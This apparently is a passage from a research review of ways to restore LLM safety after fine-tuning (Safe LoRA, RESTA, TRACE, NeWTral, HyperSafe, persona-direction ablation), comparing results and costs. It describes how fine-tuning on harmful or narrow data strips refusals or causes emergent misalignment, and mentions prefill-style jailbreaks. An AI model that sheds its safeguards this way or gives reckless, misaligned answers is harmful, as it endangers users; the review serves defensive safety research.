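Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, argue that fine-tuning preserves a model's safety behaviour but shifts it to less influential parts of the weights. They compared six chat models before and after fine-tuning on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 human-written instructions and answers. For each text in a test set, they recorded the loss of the original and fine-tuned versions of each model, which is high when a model assigns the text a low probability. They then calculated the correlation between the two versions' losses.

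In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.994 on harmful instructions, but only 0.014 on unseen Dolly examples and 0.067 on Alpaca. Across the six models, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.995 on harmful instructions and from 0.01 to 0.55 on Dolly.

A high correlation means that the texts least probable under the starting model are still the least probable under the fine-tuned model, but the fine-tuned model may no longer refuse harmful requests. If the loss on every harmful text fell by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1, even though each text had become more probable. Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B both had correlations above 0.99 on harmful text, yet fine-tuning on Dolly raised their harmful-response rates from 0% to more than 20%.

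The contrast also has a simpler explanation, which is that training on Dolly should change a model's predictions most on Dolly and similar data such as Alpaca. A better comparison would include harmless text unlike Dolly, such as court judgments. If the correlation stayed high on that text too, it would have little to do with safety.

Bach and colleagues also moved the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in small steps along two directions and mapped how the loss changed, before and after fine-tuning. The curvature of the before and after maps differed by 1.5% for harmful text and 20.4% for general text, where 0% means that the patterns match perfectly. With LoRA, the differences were 12.8% and 72.0%. The maps for harmful text again changed less, but they cover only two directions out of billions, and the same alternative explanation applies.

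Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for the damage in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights each. They fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful examples. They then compared these two updates with the alignment update, which is the same difference between aligned and pretrained weights that Safe LoRA uses. If safety had its own subspace, alignment and harmful training should both act on it, in opposite directions, so their updates should have more in common than any other pair.

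To measure what two updates share, Ponkshe and colleagues took the leading directions of each, as many as they needed to account for a chosen share of its energy. The overlap is

‖QᵀR‖² / min(k, m)

The columns of Q are the k leading directions of one update, and the columns of R are the m leading directions of the other. Each entry of QᵀR is the cosine of the angle between a direction from one set and a direction from the other. The formula adds up the squared cosines and divides by the size of the smaller set. The result is 0 if every direction in one set is at right angles to every direction in the other, and 1 if the smaller set lies within the space spanned by the larger.

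Two random sets of k and m directions in a space of d dimensions overlap by max(k, m)/d on average. Suppose two updates each have two leading directions in a space of 100 dimensions. If they share one direction and the other two are at right angles, the overlap is 0.5, compared with 0.02 expected by chance.

All the pairs overlapped by more than chance, but the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. The overlap between the alignment and harmful updates was not the largest in any layer of any model. When Ponkshe and colleagues replaced ordinary alignment with training purely on safe answers, the safety update overlapped more with the useful update than with the harmful one. They found the same pattern in a small Llama model that they made safe with a different training method, direct preference optimisation.

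This is strong evidence against a large, dominant safety subspace of the kind Safe LoRA assumes. It is weaker evidence against a small one, because the overlap measure gives most weight to the directions in which an update is largest. Any two fine-tunes of the same model might share those directions because both teach it to answer in a certain format. The harmful weights that Orgad and colleagues found, at most 0.001% of the total, would barely affect the overlap.

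*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a measurement suggesting that the specifically harmful part of what a model learns can be small. The paper calculates the first training step on insecure code and on the same code presented as teaching material, then compares how far each step would raise the probability of misaligned answers, relative to aligned ones, on unrelated prompts. Both steps would raise it in almost the same pattern across prompts (a correlation of 0.99), and the insecure-code step would raise it by only about 7% more. A first step on ordinary chat pointed toward misaligned answers slightly more than the insecure-code step did.

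Most of what this measure detects is therefore common to all fine-tuning, and the harm adds only a little. The full training runs did not confirm even that small addition. Models trained on teaching material gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained on insecure code.

Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar overlap in the activations. When they ran mathematics prompts and two sets of harmful prompts through the models, the activations from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics prompts. They consider this consistent with the success of steering, because a direction can control refusals in one model without belonging to a stable safety subspace that survives further training.

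All of their tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about emergent misalignment, where the activations do seem to share a direction. In Nadaf's study, three Qwen2.5-14B models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports moved in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

### What the skill depends on

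Even if a developer can locate the damage, the taught skill may need the same directions. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* offers the most hopeful evidence that safety and skill can be separated. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained chat models to refuse 4,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, without including general data to protect other abilities. The table compares LoRA with full fine-tuning. The attack rate is the share of WildJailbreak test prompts that succeeded.

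| Model | Attack rate: start / LoRA / full | MMLU: start / LoRA / full | Mathematics: start / LoRA / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% / 7.8% / 0.1% | 70.4 / 69.5 / 67.2 | 71.2 / 70.2 / 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3% / 0.5% / 0.1% | 54.5 / 53.5 / 9.3 | 45.8 / 45.6 / 32.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.7% / 7.2% / 0.0% | 56.8 / 53.4 / 6.3 | 10.0 / 12.6 / 0.4 |

With LoRA, the models became much safer and lost little, although Mistral's knowledge score fell by more than three points. Full fine-tuning did far more damage, and Mou and colleagues noticed that the resulting models often refused harmless requests.

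Mou and colleagues explain the difference by the geometry of the weights. The LoRA safety update lies largely at right angles to the main directions of the original weight matrices, so the two interfere little. A near-right angle is unsurprising for any low-rank update, because by the chance formula above, 32 random directions would overlap by only about 10% with the 400 leading directions of a matrix with 4,096 rows. However, the safety update was closer to a right angle than the LoRA updates they trained on code and finance.

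Mou and colleagues' result supports adding safety to a model without weakening the abilities it already has, which is encouraging for safety vectors. Repairing a fine-tuned model is harder, because the skill and the damage came from the same update. Mou and colleagues compared the safety update with the original weights, so their result doesn't show whether the update would preserve a skill the model learned later.

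Bach and colleagues' repair addresses that problem by looking for changes that the taught task will tolerate. It starts from the gradient g, the direction that makes harmful text less probable most quickly, and calculates

change = H⁻¹g

The matrix H describes how sharply the loss on the task data curves in each direction. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) and the task loss has a curvature of 10 along the first direction and 0.1 along the second. Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives (0.1, 10), so nearly all the movement is in the second direction, where it affects the task loss least. The researchers estimate H roughly, from examples of the task and some of the harmful requests.

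The next table shows the results. A lower loss on Dolly is better. The retained gains are calculated from losses with only one decimal place, so they could be off by more than 10 points.

| Model | Harmful answers: start / fine-tuned / repaired | Loss on Dolly: start / fine-tuned / repaired | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% / 21.4% / 0.0% | 2.5 / 1.1 / 1.3 | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% / 25.5% / 3.0% | 1.9 / 1.2 / 1.3 | 86% |
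| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% / 24.7% / 1.5% | 3.6 / 1.2 / 1.4 | 92% |

The repair removed more than 90% of the added harm in every model and kept most of the gain. It was less effective when an attacker supplied the first few words of a compliant answer. The success rate of these attacks on Llama-3.1 fell from 78.4% to 63.0%, about halfway to the starting model's 47.4%.

The repair may also be less selective than expected from the formula. In Qwen, the correlation between the repaired model's losses on Dolly and the starting model's rose from 0.014 to about 0.46 as the repair proceeded. Bach and colleagues count this as recovery, but it also means that the model was becoming more like the starting model on the task it had learned. Interpolation has the same effect, and they did not compare the repair with it.

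Ponkshe and colleagues tested the overlap between skill and harm more directly. They kept only the part of each update along the leading half of the alignment directions, then repeated this with a random half. Both halves contained about the same share of the update's energy. The table, calculated from their scores, shows how much of each fine-tune's effect remained. Skill is the gain on school arithmetic problems, and harm is the increase in average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

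| Model | Skill kept: alignment half / random half | Harm kept: alignment half / random half |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52% / 39% | 56% / 43% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57% / 43% | 69% / 35% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36% / 27% | 49% / 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% / 14% | 44% / 22% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60% / 50% | 52% / 25% |

The alignment directions preserved more of both effects in every model. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that a model is generally easy to change along these directions, for better or worse. This is a problem for methods that treat any update inside the alignment subspace as safe, because a harmful update had a stronger effect there than in a random subspace of the same size.

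The table also contains weak evidence of separation, which the paper does not discuss. In four of the five models, switching from the random half to the alignment half increased harm by more percentage points than it increased skill. The arithmetic scores are too coarse to support a firm conclusion, but deleting the alignment directions might remove more harm than skill.

They also tried this on models trained on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, which made up 20% of the data. The results did not support the earlier hint, because skill and harm fell together as more of the update was deleted. Deleting the alignment directions reduced skill more than deleting random ones did, without reducing harm any faster. Editing one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen model did not separate skill from harm any better.

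The deletions do not seem to have broken the models more generally. In the two Qwen models checked, MMLU scores stayed steady and refusals of harmless requests remained between about 3% and 6%. Since mathematics is a benign skill, this is the most direct evidence against selective repair by projection. It doesn't rule out repair by choosing individual weights that matter for harm but not for the task, which was not tested.

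### Removing a reckless persona

Nadaf removed a set of suspect directions and then measured both the broad misalignment and the narrow behaviour. The directions came from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as careful, so the activations differed only because of the prompt.

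Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sport and code, and kept four directions for each subject. On a scale like Ponkshe and colleagues', the sets overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with an expected 0.0008 for random sets. The model seems to represent a reckless writer in much the same way whatever the subject. Adding one of these directions to the original model's activations at each of three middle layers caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Random vectors of the same strength had no effect.

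Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on reckless financial advice and tried removing the directions in several ways. The habit score is the share of answers to finance questions that were still reckless.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers: without / with | Habit score: without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the directions from the activations during training | 27.7% / 0.0% | 0.902 / 0.000 |
| Remove them from the weight gradients during training | 26.7% / 26.6% | 0.801 / 0.819 |
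| Keep only these directions in the weight gradients | 26.7% / 11.5% | 0.801 / 0.507 |
| Remove them from the activations after training, as the model runs | 27.9% / 17.7% | – |

In the first experiment, Nadaf removed the directions from the model's activations at three layers during training and restored them for the test, so the 0.0% reflects what the weights had learned. Removing random directions instead left 27.5% of answers misaligned. The result held when the model trained on the data for twice as long.

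The reckless financial advice also disappeared. Nadaf's target was to lose at most 5 points of the habit score, but the model lost all 90. This may be because reckless financial advice is an example of the reckless character, so removing the character must also remove the advice.

But the definition of the habit score made this result almost inevitable. A judge rated every answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and the habit score counted the finance answers rated below 50. Anything that makes all answers more aligned will therefore push the score toward zero.

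The control with a harmless fine-tune has the same flaw. For a harmless task, the score counts aligned answers, so any well-behaved model would score a perfect 1.000 whether or not it had learned anything. The control's score of 1.000 under the same intervention therefore doesn't show that benign skills survive. Nadaf points this out, and ran no general test of ability on the models trained without the directions. As a result, the experiment can't distinguish removing misalignment from removing the model's ability to represent such a character at all.

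Removing the same directions from the weight gradients had almost no effect. This kept weight updates from writing along those directions, but the original weights could already do so, and fine-tuning could perhaps strengthen that output indirectly by changing the inputs those weights receive. The two experiments also fine-tuned different sets of matrices, so each result can be compared only with its own controls. When training could use only the suspect directions, misalignment fell by more than half, but the narrow habit also fell by over a third.

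The result after training matters most for repair. Nadaf removed the directions while the finished model ran, which eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Soligo and colleagues had removed nearly all of it from the same model family by taking directions from misaligned models and ablating them at every layer. Nadaf took the directions from the aligned model and ablated them at three of the 48 layers, so later layers may have added the misalignment back.

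Nadaf's three attempts to edit the finished weights all failed. One edit subtracted the persona directions from the update, but they made up only 0.3% of it, and the misalignment remained. Another removed them from the matrices that write to the residual stream. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of them lay in the subspace the edit was meant to clear. All three attempts used the same method of translating activation directions into weights, which may be a poor one. Nadaf judged the edits by the probabilities of prepared answers, not by what the models wrote.

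Despite these failures, narrow and broad misbehaviour can be separated in principle. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (ICLR 2026), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found that a model can learn only the narrow misbehaviour, but that this solution is less stable than the general one. A model can therefore have weights that make it give bad medical advice without misbehaving more broadly. Finding such weights starting from a model that has already learned the general solution is a different task, and further training might push a repaired model back toward the general solution.

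### What this implies for benign skills

Developers should worry less about the persona results when the skill is arithmetic or Hindi, since neither involves acting like a reckless character. Skills that require portraying bad behaviour are a harder case, such as writing convincing villains for a novelist or imitating scammers for fraud-prevention training.

In another experiment, Nadaf prevented training from changing the weights along directions that three misaligned models shared. This made misaligned answers to general questions somewhat less probable, although the statistical evidence was borderline. It also greatly weakened the model's ability to play a competent bad adviser on request. A measure of how strongly the model prefers an in-character answer fell from 9.31 to 3.50, whereas blocking random directions left it at 9.56. Bach and colleagues likewise expect their repair to work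 less well for creative writing, where safety and the task may conflict.

For ordinary skills, repaired models have often kept most of the gain from fine-tuning, as with RESTA on Llama-2. Such results don't prove that skill and damage occupy different directions, because interpolation shrinks the fine-tuning change by the same fraction in every direction, and it still removed most of the added harm from Farn and colleagues' medical Llama model without any loss of skill.

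A repair can therefore succeed even if both premises of the argument are false, as long as harm and skill respond differently to the size of the update. Peng and colleagues' safety basin would make them respond differently.

This may also explain why Ponkshe and colleagues' mixed models lost skill and harmfulness together. A fifth of their training data was harmful, which could have moved the models far outside the basin, whereas a harmless dataset might leave a model just outside it.

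Any selective edit therefore needs to be compared with an update that is simply scaled down, a control that CSULoRA lacked. The comparison is fairest when both models have the same harmful-response rate.

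## What each repair costs in data, access and computation

Scaling down an update takes one multiplication and no examples, which makes it the least demanding repair and a useful control. More selective methods usually require something extra, such as harmful examples, a second set of weights or a training run. Researchers often describe their methods as "data-free" or "training-free", but these labels may apply to only part of the procedure.

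### What "data-free" and "training-free" mean

A repair is strictly data-free if the developer can compute it from weights alone, without running any text through a model. It is training-free if no step uses optimisation, such as gradient descent, to learn new weights. Antidote is training-free because it learns no new weights, but it is not data-free because it uses 2,000 harmful examples to score the existing ones.

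A label such as "data-free" or "training-free" may be true of only one stage of a repair. Some methods need preparation, which the developer does once for each starting model. The developer then applies the repair to each fine-tuned model and chooses settings such as a strength or a threshold. For RESTA, Bhardwaj and colleagues prepared a safety vector using an unsafe copy of the model, which they trained on 100 harmful question-answer pairs. Adding the finished vector to another fine-tune of the same starting model requires no further data or training.

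Hsu and colleagues call Safe LoRA data-free and training-free because it needs only the pretrained and aligned weights. This is accurate for the calculation itself if the model's maker has published both sets. If the pretrained weights are unavailable, the developer can use a deliberately unsafe copy of the model instead, but making one requires harmful examples and a training run.

The table shows what a developer needs to compute and apply each repair, leaving aside the choice of settings.

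| Repair | Examples | Reference models | Access | Training | Extra work when the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective training | About 100 to several thousand good answers | None | A fine-tuning service is enough | For each model | None |
| Interpolation | None | Aligned starting model, or a separate LoRA update | Weights | None | None |
| RESTA | 100 harmful questions with answers | Aligned starting model and an unsafe copy | Weights | Once per starting model | None |
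| Safe LoRA | None | Pretrained and aligned models | Weights | None | None |
| SafeMERGE | 100 to 2,500 harmful requests with safe answers | Pretrained and aligned models, safe adapter | Weights | Once per starting model | None |
| Antidote | 2,000 harmful requests with answers | None | Weights and activations | None | None |
| Restoring weights (Yang and colleagues) | 256 harmful prompts, plus task examples | Aligned starting model | Weights, activations and gradients | None | None |
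| Ablation | Misaligned and aligned answers | None | Activations | None | A small calculation per token, or none if written into the weights |
| SPECTRA | Harmful and harmless prompts | Aligned starting model | Weights and activations | None | None |

Customers of a closed model can't use most of these methods because they can't read or change the weights, though they can upload corrective data to a fine-tuning service. The company that runs the service can use any method in the table. Someone who downloads an adapter from a public site has full access to the weights but usually not to the data that trained them.

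Corrective training needs the most examples, but a provider might be able to reuse one set for many models. Askin and colleagues found that most of their corrective datasets worked regardless of which kind of harmful data had caused the damage.

Reference models mainly take up storage. A model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at the usual precision. Hsu and colleagues keep the difference between the two sets of weights on disk and load it onto the graphics processor (GPU) one layer at a time, so the GPU never has to hold several whole models.

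### Choosing the settings takes data too

Nearly every method has a setting that the developer can choose only by testing, such as the fraction *a* in interpolation or the layer in ablation. The developer must test each candidate setting on both harmful requests and the taught task.

If a developer tries nine values of *a*, as Farn and colleagues did, and tests each on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and 200 task questions, the model has to write 6,480 answers. At an assumed 10 answers per second, that takes about 11 minutes, and a second model then has to judge the answers. The interpolation takes only seconds. The developer also needs fresh questions for the final check, because the best of nine scores on one test set is probably partly luck.

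Harmful test requests are free to download, and most developers already have test questions for their own task, so a "data-free" method spares them only the examples used to compute the repair. Someone who downloaded another person's adapter may have no task questions, and then can't tell how much task skill a given repair setting destroys.

Using one repair strength for every model would spare a provider from tuning it for each, but a strength that makes one model safer can badly damage another's skills. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on harmful examples and the other on harmless dialogue summaries. Raising RESTA's strength increased the harmful copy's share of safe answers from 10.5% to 74.4% but cut the other copy's summary score from 50.4% to 6.3%. A model trained only on harmful examples has no benign skill to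 preserve, so the provider could discard its update, but identifying such models also takes testing.

### How long the repairs take

Hsu and colleagues report that their fast operator takes 0.009 seconds to build and their exact one takes 2.17 seconds. These times are probably for a single matrix. If so, the 64 matrices in their Llama-2 experiments would take about half a second with the fast operator and more than two minutes with the exact one.

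Training takes much longer. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) timed LoRA fine-tuning with an added safety objective on a machine with two H200 GPUs. One adapter took 17 minutes for Qwen2.5-7B, 63 minutes for Gemma-2-27B and 2.6 hours for Llama-3.1-70B. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the Qwen adapter would cost less than $2 and the Llama adapter about $16. For a developer with one model, the difference between half a second and 17 minutes is hardly a reason to choose one method over another.

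Training-free methods are not always faster, either. Li and colleagues timed several repairs on fully fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Safe LoRA took 123 seconds per model, probably because it had to process whole weight matrices instead of small LoRA matrices. OneShot, which briefly trains the damaged model on a single harmful question and its refusal, took 15 seconds.

### Translating unsafe adapters into safe ones

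Some researchers do most of the work in advance, so that one compute-intensive training run can serve many fine-tuned models. Arazzi and colleagues do this for downloaded adapters with NeWTral (neural weight translation), a neural network that takes the LoRA matrices of an unsafe adapter and produces safer ones. They used pretrained models without safety training, so fine-tuning had no refusal behavior to remove. They wanted each adapter to behave as if its publisher had mixed safety examples into the training data.

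The method is described as data-free at deployment because the person applying it needs no examples, but preparing it takes many. For each base model, the researchers trained about 80 adapters in eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry, and then trained a safe version of each on the same data plus safety examples. The translator learned from eight pairs of original and safe adapters per field, 64 pairs in all. If each of those 128 adapters took 414 seconds, the shortest training time reported for Qwen2.5-7B, making them would take nearly 15 hours. A different base model needs a new set.

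NeWTral combines two translators. The cautious one preserves expertise but leaves more harmful behaviour, while the aggressive one moves adapters from every field to nearly the same place and erases much of what made them different. A third network, the router, looks at simple statistics of each LoRA matrix, such as its length and largest entry, and mixes the two outputs:

W_repaired = (1 − g) · W_cautious + g · W_aggressive

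The router chooses g separately for each matrix, and in Qwen2.5-7B it averaged between 0.18 and 0.30 for the different types of matrix.

Across seven models with 7 to 72 billion weights, the repair lowered the share of harmful answers from 60–74% to 5–22%, as judged by the safety model Llama Guard. Accuracy on 160 questions from the adapters' fields fell by an average of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the safe twins. The loss ranged from zero in Gemma-2-9B to 8.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are drops in total accuracy, and calculating how much of the gain from fine-tuning remained would also require the pretrained models' scores.

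The method worked less well on adapters that other people had made. Across 14 adapters from Hugging Face, the share of coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve improved, and two became 4 and 6 percentage points more harmful. The translator takes matrices of rank 32, so an adapter of another rank must be converted first.

Applying NeWTral to Qwen2.5-7B took 565 seconds, a little over half as long as training an adapter with the safety objective. Arazzi and colleagues write that the time doesn't grow with model size, but they report a time only for this model. Their claim seems unlikely, because Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers to translate and Qwen2.5-7B has 28. NeWTral's main benefit is that it can repair an adapter without the adapter's training data, since it isn't especially quick.

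### Whether one correction can fit every model

Arazzi and colleagues designed a translator because they doubted that any fixed correction would work. They trained eight unsafe adapters on Qwen2.5-7B, one per field, and calculated the correction for each by subtracting its update from that of its safe twin. The average cosine between corrections from different fields was 0.028, so the medical and legal corrections, for example, pointed in almost unrelated directions.

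This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the cosine between an unsafe adapter and its safe counterpart was only 0.207, even though both had learned from the same field data. The difference between them must include much besides safety, including chance differences between training runs. Training the same unsafe adapter twice with different random seeds would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

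A low cosine similarity also doesn't rule out a shared correction, because each pair of twins shows only one way to make a model safe, and another way may work for all the pairs.

### Learning one patch from simulated damage

Li and colleagues looked for such a route. Their method, TRACE, trains a single LoRA adapter, called a patch, for each aligned starting model. The provider then adds the patch φ to every fine-tuned version:

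θ_repaired = θ + Δθ + φ

To prepare the patch, they damage a copy of the model gradually and train the patch to repair it at every stage. Each round has two steps:

1. Switch the patch off and train the copy on a batch of harmful examples and a batch of ordinary ones.
2. Freeze the copy, switch the patch on, and train only the patch, using refusals of harmful requests and good answers to ordinary ones.

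TRACE trains on 5,000 harmful examples and 5,000 ordinary instructions, going through them ten times. Its second step pairs every harmful request with the same one-sentence refusal. TRACE therefore does corrective training in advance, on a stand-in for the model to be repaired.

The gradual damage was essential. In one test on Llama, the full method made 100% of answers to harmful requests safe. A patch trained only on the undamaged model reached 16%, and one trained only on the most damaged version reached 9%. Without ordinary examples in both steps, the patch made the model repeat the same few tokens.

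The table shows results for models fine-tuned on a benign task mixed with harmful examples. The task scores measure word overlap for summaries and accuracy for database queries and arithmetic.

| Model and task | Safe answers: fine-tuned / repaired | Task score: fine-tuned / repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | 11% / 100% | 47 / 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, database queries | 20% / 98% | 76 / 77 |
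| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 12% / 100% | 40 / 40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, summaries | 2% / 98% | 50 / 50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, database queries | 4% / 94% | 77 / 78 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, arithmetic | 1% / 100% | 59 / 57 |

TRACE needed only one fixed patch for each of the two starting models, whatever the task. This is evidence against the idea that every field needs its own correction. But Li and colleagues started with aligned models, so the patch may only have had to restore their refusals, while Arazzi and colleagues had to add refusals to models that never had any.

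The safety scores may also overstate the improvement. Li and colleagues had a second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, count refusals in copies of Llama trained only on harmful data. By its count, the unrepaired model for one of the three datasets already refused 58% of harmful requests, although the main judge had rated only 10% of that model's answers safe. The patch raised refusals to 96%, so the repair still looks good, but the model was less damaged to begin with than the main score implies.

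The patch lowered Llama's MMLU score only slightly, from 68.3 to 68.0. MMLU doesn't measure whether the model now refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Li and colleagues leave that question to future work, but it is important because the training used one stock refusal.

### Generating a filter for each model

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned model's weights unchanged and attaches a small side network, which uses the model's activations to score each prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). Prompts that score above 0.5 get a refusal, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest as usual. HyperSafe is therefore closer to a filter than a repair, and like other methods that only add refusals, it can do little about emergent misalignment.

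A hypernetwork, a network that produces another network's weights, generates a different filter for each fine-tuned model. Aliev and colleagues first fine-tuned a starting model on 18 datasets. For each resulting version, they trained a side network to serve as the filter, using about 7,000 harmful examples and prompts from that version's task. They then trained the hypernetwork to predict each side network's weights from the fine-tuned model's average activations.

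For a new model, the developer supplies 50 prompts from its task, and generating the filter takes less than a minute on one GPU. This stage needs no training or safety data. With only 10 prompts, the filter blocked more harmless questions, and accuracy on one reading test fell from 86.9% to 82.3%. The side network adds 3% to 4% to the number of weights and must check every prompt, but it doesn't slow the generation of answers to prompts that pass.

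For each starting model, Aliev and colleagues compared HyperSafe with OneShot on 12 fine-tunes that the hypernetwork had not seen in training. They measured harmful answers on BeaverTails, and the table gives averages over the 12 fine-tunes. The retained gains are calculated from the average task scores.

| Model | Harmful answers: start / fine-tuned | Harmful answers: HyperSafe / OneShot | Retained gain: HyperSafe / OneShot |
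|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.0% / 22.4% | 0.1% / 0.7% | 96% / 29% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.6% / 19.2% | 0.1% / 4.9% | 99% / 67% |

Some losses were larger than the averages suggest. For Llama-3-8B, HyperSafe kept only 79% of the gain on sorting news articles and 60% on Dolly, a set of human-written instructions. The near-zero harm rates also don't measure how often the filter blocks harmless prompts. The harmless test prompts came from the same tasks as the 50 calibration prompts, so they resembled the prompts used to calibrate the filter. Asking a model fine-tuned on sports news a harmless chemistry question would be a harder test of the filter.

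Most of OneShot's losses came from large drops on a few tasks. It cut Llama's score on school science questions from 86.6% to 18.8% but barely lowered scores on several other tasks. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern, with a drop from 81% to 19% on database queries and little change on summaries or arithmetic. Repairing a model with one corrective example takes very few resources, but a developer who does so has to test the skill taught by fine-tuning carefully.

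### When preparation pays for itself

If one repair takes F₁ seconds to prepare and v₁ seconds for each model, and another takes F₂ and v₂, the first becomes cheaper overall when the number of models exceeds

(F₁ − F₂) / (v₂ − v₁)

In Li and colleagues' timings for Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE took 1,244.86 seconds to prepare and 0.41 seconds per model, while RESTA took 140.25 seconds to prepare and 6.71 seconds per model. TRACE therefore takes 1,104.61 seconds longer to prepare but saves 6.30 seconds on each model, so it takes less total time from the 176th model onward (1,104.61 / 6.30 ≈ 175.3). The next table gives the same calculation for the other repairs, including EnchTable, Wu and colleagues' version of the safety vector.

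| Repair | Preparation | Time per model | Total for one model | Total for 1,000 models | TRACE is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneShot | None | 15.0 s | 15 s | 4.2 hours | 86 models |
| RESTA | 140 s | 6.7 s | 2.4 minutes | 1.9 hours | 176 models |
| Safe LoRA | 218 s | 123.1 s | 5.7 minutes | 34 hours | 9 models |
| EnchTable | 140 s | 430.3 s | 9.5 minutes | 120 hours | 3 models |
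| TRACE | 1,245 s | 0.4 s | 21 minutes | 28 minutes | – |

These times exclude loading and saving the models, which every method requires and which could easily take longer than the six-second difference between RESTA and TRACE. The experiments ran on a machine with eight GPUs. At $3 per GPU-hour, EnchTable would cost about $2,900 for 1,000 models, or less than $3 each, even if all eight GPUs were busy throughout. Computation alone would seldom determine which method to use, though a provider with thousands of customers might care about the delay.

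Tuning changes the calculation much more. In the earlier example, one round of tests took 72 seconds. If a provider tests nine strengths of RESTA on each model but tests TRACE only once per model, RESTA needs eight extra rounds, or 576 seconds, per model. TRACE then takes less total computing time from the second model onward instead of from the 176th, provided its fixed patch works well enough on each model without tuning.

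## How reliable the repairs are

A fixed patch saves a provider work only if it succeeds on models that its makers never tested. Any other repair faces the same problem, because a good result on one model after one fine-tune is weak evidence about the next. A developer would want to know five things about a repair:

- Does it work on different starting models?
- Does it work whatever the fine-tuning taught?
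- Does it still work when someone repeats the fine-tune with a different random seed?
- Does it hold up on prompts that resemble the harmful training data?
- Does it last if the developer fine-tunes the repaired model again?

Most of the evidence concerns models and tasks, and much of it comes from papers that promote a rival method.

### How older repairs score in newer papers

Researchers who publish a new repair method usually test older ones for comparison. These baseline scores are useful because the older methods' inventors did not choose the models or tasks. They are also biased, since researchers have much more reason to tune their own method carefully than a competitor's.

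*SafeMERGE* compares several methods on four models, each fine-tuned on school arithmetic (GSM8K) or biomedical questions (PubMedQA). Each cell in the table gives the share of the added harm that the method removed, measured on the DirectHarm requests, and the retained gain on the task, both calculated from the paper's scores. The interpolation column shows a method that the paper calls RESTA-Instruct and attributes to Farn and colleagues. SafeInstr is a form of prevention because it adds safety examples before fine-tuning.

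| Model and task | Interpolation | RESTA | Safe LoRA | SafeInstr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, arithmetic | 80% / 69% | 89% / 48% | 77% / 74% | 89% / 71% |
| Llama-2-7B, biomedical | 59% / 53% | 89% / 11% | 24% / 93% | 4% / 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 87% / 74% | 96% / 9% | 78% / 92% | 93% / 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biomedical | 76% / 68% | 108% / 30% | 56% / 89% | 96% / 93% |
| Qwen-2-7B, arithmetic | 111% / 93% | 92% / 20% | 42% / 136% | 163% / 122% |
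| Qwen-2-7B, biomedical | 108% / 82% | 96% / 37% | 83% / 153% | 173% / 107% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, arithmetic | 56% / 50% | 48% / 8% | 34% / 105% | 122% / 104% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, biomedical | 88% / 79% | 75% / 18% | 52% / 105% | 118% / 107% |

A harm figure above 100% means the repaired model was safer than the starting model. In five of the eight rows, fine-tuning had added less than 8 percentage points of harm, so a few answers can change the figure considerably.

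RESTA removed most of the harm in nearly every case but always kept less than half of the gain. Bhardwaj and colleagues had reported that it kept about 80% of the gain for their LoRA models and all of it for Llama-2 on arithmetic, where this table shows 48%. Safe LoRA kept the skills about as well as Hsu and colleagues had found but removed between 24% and 83% of the harm, compared with 72% and 86% in their summarising tests on two Llama models.

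The fine-tuning task mattered as much as the model. In Llama-2, Safe LoRA removed 77% of the harm after arithmetic training but only 24% after biomedical training. In both Qwen models it worked better after biomedical training, so neither task was consistently harder to repair. SafeInstr was the most dependable method. It removed at least 89% of the harm in seven of the eight rows, but failed almost completely in the eighth.

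The paper's own method balanced safety and skill better than all of these, but the researchers also tuned it more. They searched for the best similarity threshold for each model family and found values from 0.65 to 0.75. For Qwen-2, they show this choice on the same arithmetic and DirectHarm tests used in the comparison.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compared CSULoRA with the older methods, which they left at their default settings, on two small models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, both models had answered fewer than 3% of the harmful requests. Safe Pruning LoRA, Ao and colleagues' method, deletes ten LoRA layers.

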